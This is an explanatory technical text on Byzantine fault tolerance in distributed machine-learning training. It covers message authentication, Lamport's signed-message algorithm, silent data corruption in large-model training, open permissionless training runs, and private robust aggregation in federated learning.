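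In a complete network of ten nodes, authentication roughly doubles most of the limits:

| Task | Budget per round | Without authentication | With authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | edges anywhere | 4 | 8 |
| Exact agreement | edges in and out, per node | 2 | 4 |
| Approximate agreement | edges anywhere | 4 | 17 |
| Approximate agreement | incoming edges per receiver | 2 | 4 |

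The last figure follows from Charron-Bost and colleagues' condition that some node can reach all the others. If each receiver can lose at most b messages, a group that receives no messages from outside must have at least n − b members. Two separate groups of that size cannot exist if n > 2b, so 2b + 1 nodes are enough. Seven nodes are therefore enough to tolerate three bad incoming edges per receiver, instead of 13.

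One limit stays where it was: exact agreement is still impossible if the budget limits only incoming faults.

In training, authentication removes the need to trim when all nodes are honest. In the ten-node example where RESIST ignored node 1's unusual data even without an attack, authentication would let the nodes use ordinary averaging and find the right answer. An adversary could still hide those data by deleting everything node 1 sends, but the other nodes would know its messages were missing.

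### A Byzantine node signs its own lies

Authentication does not make a Byzantine node's messages true, because the node can sign them with its own key. Worker E could have properly signed the gradient (−27, −27) that it sent to reverse the server's step, and the signature would have shown only that the gradient came from E.

Signatures expose equivocation. If a node signs two different messages for the same round, anyone who sees both has proof that it is faulty. However, the receivers must compare what they received, which requires extra communication. The Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity attacks both depend on sending neighbours different models, so comparing signed models should reveal them. The comparison would not reveal a node that sends everyone the same false model.

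### The signed-message algorithm

Three generals can cope with one traitor if they sign their messages, but not with oral messages. For signed messages, Lamport and colleagues add a fourth assumption, A4, to their three about delivery. Under A4, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and anyone can verify a signature.

Suppose the commander is a traitor who signs "attack" for L1 and "retreat" for L2. The lieutenants show each other their orders. Both now hold the same two signed orders, so they know the commander is a traitor and apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating when the orders conflict. If L2 is the traitor instead, he cannot forge the loyal commander's signature on a "retreat" order, so L1 holds only "attack" and obeys it.

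The general algorithm, SM(m), withstands m traitors and takes m + 1 rounds:

1. The commander signs an order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant who receives a properly signed order for the first time records it. If it carries fewer than m lieutenants' signatures, he adds his own and sends it to every lieutenant who has not yet signed it.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies the same rule to the set of orders he has recorded. If the set contains one order, he obeys it, and if it is empty, he retreats.

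The signatures prevent traitors from holding back a second order until the last round, then showing it to one loyal lieutenant who has no time to pass it on. An order that arrives in the last round must carry m lieutenants' signatures. Since there are two orders, the commander must be a traitor, so at most m − 1 lieutenants are traitors. At least one of the m signers is therefore loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else.

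This works for any number of traitors because the lieutenants never take a majority vote. A single genuine signature is enough, and traitors can't forge one, whereas with oral messages true reports have to outnumber false ones. Ten generals can cope with eight traitors in nine rounds, compared with only three traitors using oral messages.

The result applies to sending one general's order. If ten nodes each broadcast a gradient this way and take the median, most of the gradients must still come from honest nodes. Signatures therefore let ten nodes without a server tolerate four Byzantine nodes instead of three, but the nodes must relay every gradient through five rounds.

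### Failed lines

With signed messages, a failed line no longer has to be counted as a failed processor. Lamport and colleagues assume that a broken line cannot forge a signature, so the algorithm needs only enough working lines to connect the loyal generals in a network. If any two loyal generals are at most d steps apart in that network, SM(m + d − 1) tolerates m traitors.

In Dolev's ring of four nodes, x and y could communicate only through u or w, and the ring could not tolerate one faulty relay. If x signs its messages, a faulty u can only withhold them, and w can still deliver them to y.

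Signatures also remove the need to count honest nodes as Byzantine because their edges are corrupted. Without signatures, when an adversary corrupted the ring of edges 1→2, 2→3, …, 10→1 in a complete network of ten nodes, we had to count at least five nodes as Byzantine. With signatures, we can remove those ten links instead. The other 35 still connect every pair of nodes in at most two steps, so the guarantee covers all ten nodes. This assumes that the same links fail in every round. If the failed links change between rounds, the omission thresholds apply.

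### What authentication does not cover

**An edge attacker that steals node A's key can impersonate A.** It can alter A's messages and sign the results, so A looks Byzantine to the other nodes even though it computes correctly. If each pair of nodes in a ten-node network shares a separate key, one stolen key exposes two of the 90 directed edges. A stolen signing key exposes all nine of its owner's outgoing edges. SM(m) still works if the traitors and the nodes with stolen keys together number at most m, but its guarantee doesn't cover the nodes with stolen keys. It tolerates the thefts because Lamport and colleagues assume nothing about a traitor's signature.

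An adversary that controls enough edges can also isolate a node by dropping its messages. In a complete network of ten nodes, it can silence one node by dropping nine messages per round.

Some networks may not be able to use cryptography. Fang, Dixit and colleagues consider methods that rely on secret keys unsuitable where there are no secure links, and their examples of networks without a server include sensors and household devices. A very small sensor may also lack the power to sign every reading, but this is less of a problem in training, because a device that can compute a gradient can easily compute an authentication tag for it. Distributing the keys safely is probably harder.

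Finally, data can become corrupted before the sender signs them or after the receiver has checked them. This happens regularly in large training runs.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip calculates a wrong result without raising an error. In *Gemini* (2023), a report on the language model of that name, Google's engineers wrote that they expected it to affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives measured rates for a later model. The system repeated about 0.25% of training steps because of suspected corruption, and 6% of those repeats, or about one training step in 6,700, turned out to involve genuine hardware faults.

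Silent data corruption is a fault in the node. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy machines doing identical calculations. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from one type of calculation were wrong, while some machines made no errors in that test. They treated the network as reliable because it uses parity checks or error-correcting codes. Signatures would not have helped, because the faulty machine would have signed its wrong gradient. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes the corruption as bypassing error-correcting codes.

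These faults are usually much milder than a Byzantine attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the error in a step's gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's length. A trimmed mean might not separate such a small error from the normal differences between workers. But the errors can accumulate. Models trained on faulty machines had a similar loss but drifted to different parameters, and fine-tuning on some of the machines caused sudden jumps in the loss that could ruin the model.

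The usual defence is to repeat the calculation. Google's system replays a suspicious step and compares checksums from each device to find the faulty one. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeat only some of the calculations. They deliberately flipped bits in small language models and found that errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight the model gives each word, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Their system calculates these values twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For most other calculations, it repeats the step if the size of a worker's values is too far from the median of the other workers.

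The system protects gradients by scaling them all up, which makes a bit flip more likely to shrink a value than to enlarge it. Flipping one exponent bit from 0 to 1 can multiply a number by 2³², about four billion, while flipping the same bit from 1 to 0 divides it by as much. Small numbers have more zeros in the exponent, so scaling them up leaves fewer zeros to flip. The whole method adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

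Repetition works because a passing fault is unlikely to produce the same error twice, but a Byzantine node could produce the same error every time. The Byzantine model is therefore stronger than a data centre needs for these accidental faults, and an operator who owns the machines can use repetition, which takes fewer resources.

Most hardware failures are milder still. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B model. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six of them to silent corruption. The six don't include any corruption that nobody noticed.

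### Open training runs

When strangers contribute their own machines over the internet, the operator must plan for deliberately Byzantine nodes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. Each participant trains its copy for 30 steps and uploads the resulting change, which serves as its gradient. A validator tests a sample of these updates by applying each one and checking whether the model's loss falls. To catch participants who copy others' updates, it also gives a negative score to any participant whose update lowers the loss more on random data than on the data assigned to that participant.

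The scoring scheme comes from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They acknowledge that it may miss some malicious behaviour, and that one huge update could do damage before the participant's score falls. To limit that damage, they scale all accepted updates to the same length. In the five-worker example, if we scale every vector to the median length of 5, worker E's (−27, −27) becomes (−3.54, −3.54), and the mean of all five is (1.64, 2.10). The server then steps in roughly the right direction, but the result is still 1.63 away from the honest mean, compared with 1.00 for the coordinate-wise median. A shift hidden among the honest updates would also get through unchanged.

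Participants in both runs exchange updates through cloud storage, so they don't need direct links to each other. This simplifies the network but makes training depend on the storage provider.

Avraham and colleagues' system, Agora, makes more use of authentication. In its public run, 330 contributor machines helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. A central service checks that a new machine runs unmodified software, then signs a credential containing its public key and an expiry date. Machines check each other's credentials when they connect, and each must prove it holds the matching private key. The protocol also blocks replays. The operator can refuse to renew a misbehaving machine's credential, which also limits how long a stolen key is useful.

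In Agora, authenticating messages stops attacks by outsiders, so the edge faults that remain are mostly omissions, as the theory predicts. Home connections are slow, and machines left the run 607 times. When messages are late or missing, the other machines average what they have received. In tests with a smaller model, training suffered only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%. Agora uses an ordinary weighted mean, which a single Byzantine node can control, so it depends on its admission checks to keep such nodes out.

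Agora also splits the model between machines, so they exchange intermediate results as well as parameters. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that most work on Byzantine faults covers only parameter gradients, and proposes a way to verify what passes between layers. The simplest alternative, duplicating every calculation, would leave only 160 of 320 machines doing new work.

### Federated learning on phones

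A phone's owner may send a poisoned update, which is a node fault, and a poor connection may lose or delay an honest update, which is an edge fault. The servers that combine the updates may also be faulty.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux et al., 2026) distinguishes "model-Byzantine" participants, which send well-formed but harmful updates, from "fully Byzantine" ones, which may also stop, omit messages or equivocate. Its protocol uses several servers, some of which may be fully Byzantine, and clients accept a result only if enough servers have signed it.

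A signature cannot stop a server from ignoring a client, so the protocol randomly reassigns clients to servers in every round. If two of ten servers drop everything they receive, a client has a 20% chance of getting one of them in any round, but only a 0.03% chance of getting one five times in a row. The protocol also favours clients that have been silent in recent rounds, which helps phones with slow connections.

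### When privacy hides the outliers

Updates can reveal the data behind them, so many federated systems encrypt or mask each update and let the server see only the total. This conflicts with outlier filtering, because the server cannot see which updates are extreme. Adding random noise to each update is an alternative, but it makes robust rules less accurate, as mini-batch noise does.

Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, get around this by finding the median without revealing any individual value. Their protocol, Giskard, repeatedly asks how many values are at most p, and narrows the range according to the answer. In the five-worker example, the first coordinates are −27, 1, 2, 3 and 6. With a starting range from −32 to 32, the search goes as follows:

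| p | Values at most p | At least three? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 to 32 |
| 16 | 5 | yes | 0 to 16 |
| 8 | 5 | yes | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | no | 1 to 2 |

The search ends at 2, the true median. Each participant answers only 0 or 1 and splits the answer into secret shares. Small committees add up the shares and reveal only the total, with some noise added. A Byzantine participant can lie, but each lie changes a count by at most one, however extreme the value it pretends to have.

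For six questions and a privacy budget of ρ = 0.1 for the coordinate, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 5.5. Noise that large would make the answers useless with five participants but would hardly matter with 10,000. A real model has many coordinates, so the total privacy loss is larger unless each coordinate gets a smaller budget and therefore more noise.

Giskard can handle a million participants, each sending far less data than in earlier protocols of this kind. But it tolerates Byzantine nodes only if they make up less than a quarter of participants, whereas a trusted server that sees every update can tolerate almost half by using a median. With 100 participants, the limits are 24 and 49 Byzantine nodes, respectively. Touat and colleagues also assume authenticated, encrypted channels that deliver every honest message within a known time, so their guarantee does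 not cover an edge adversary that drops messages.
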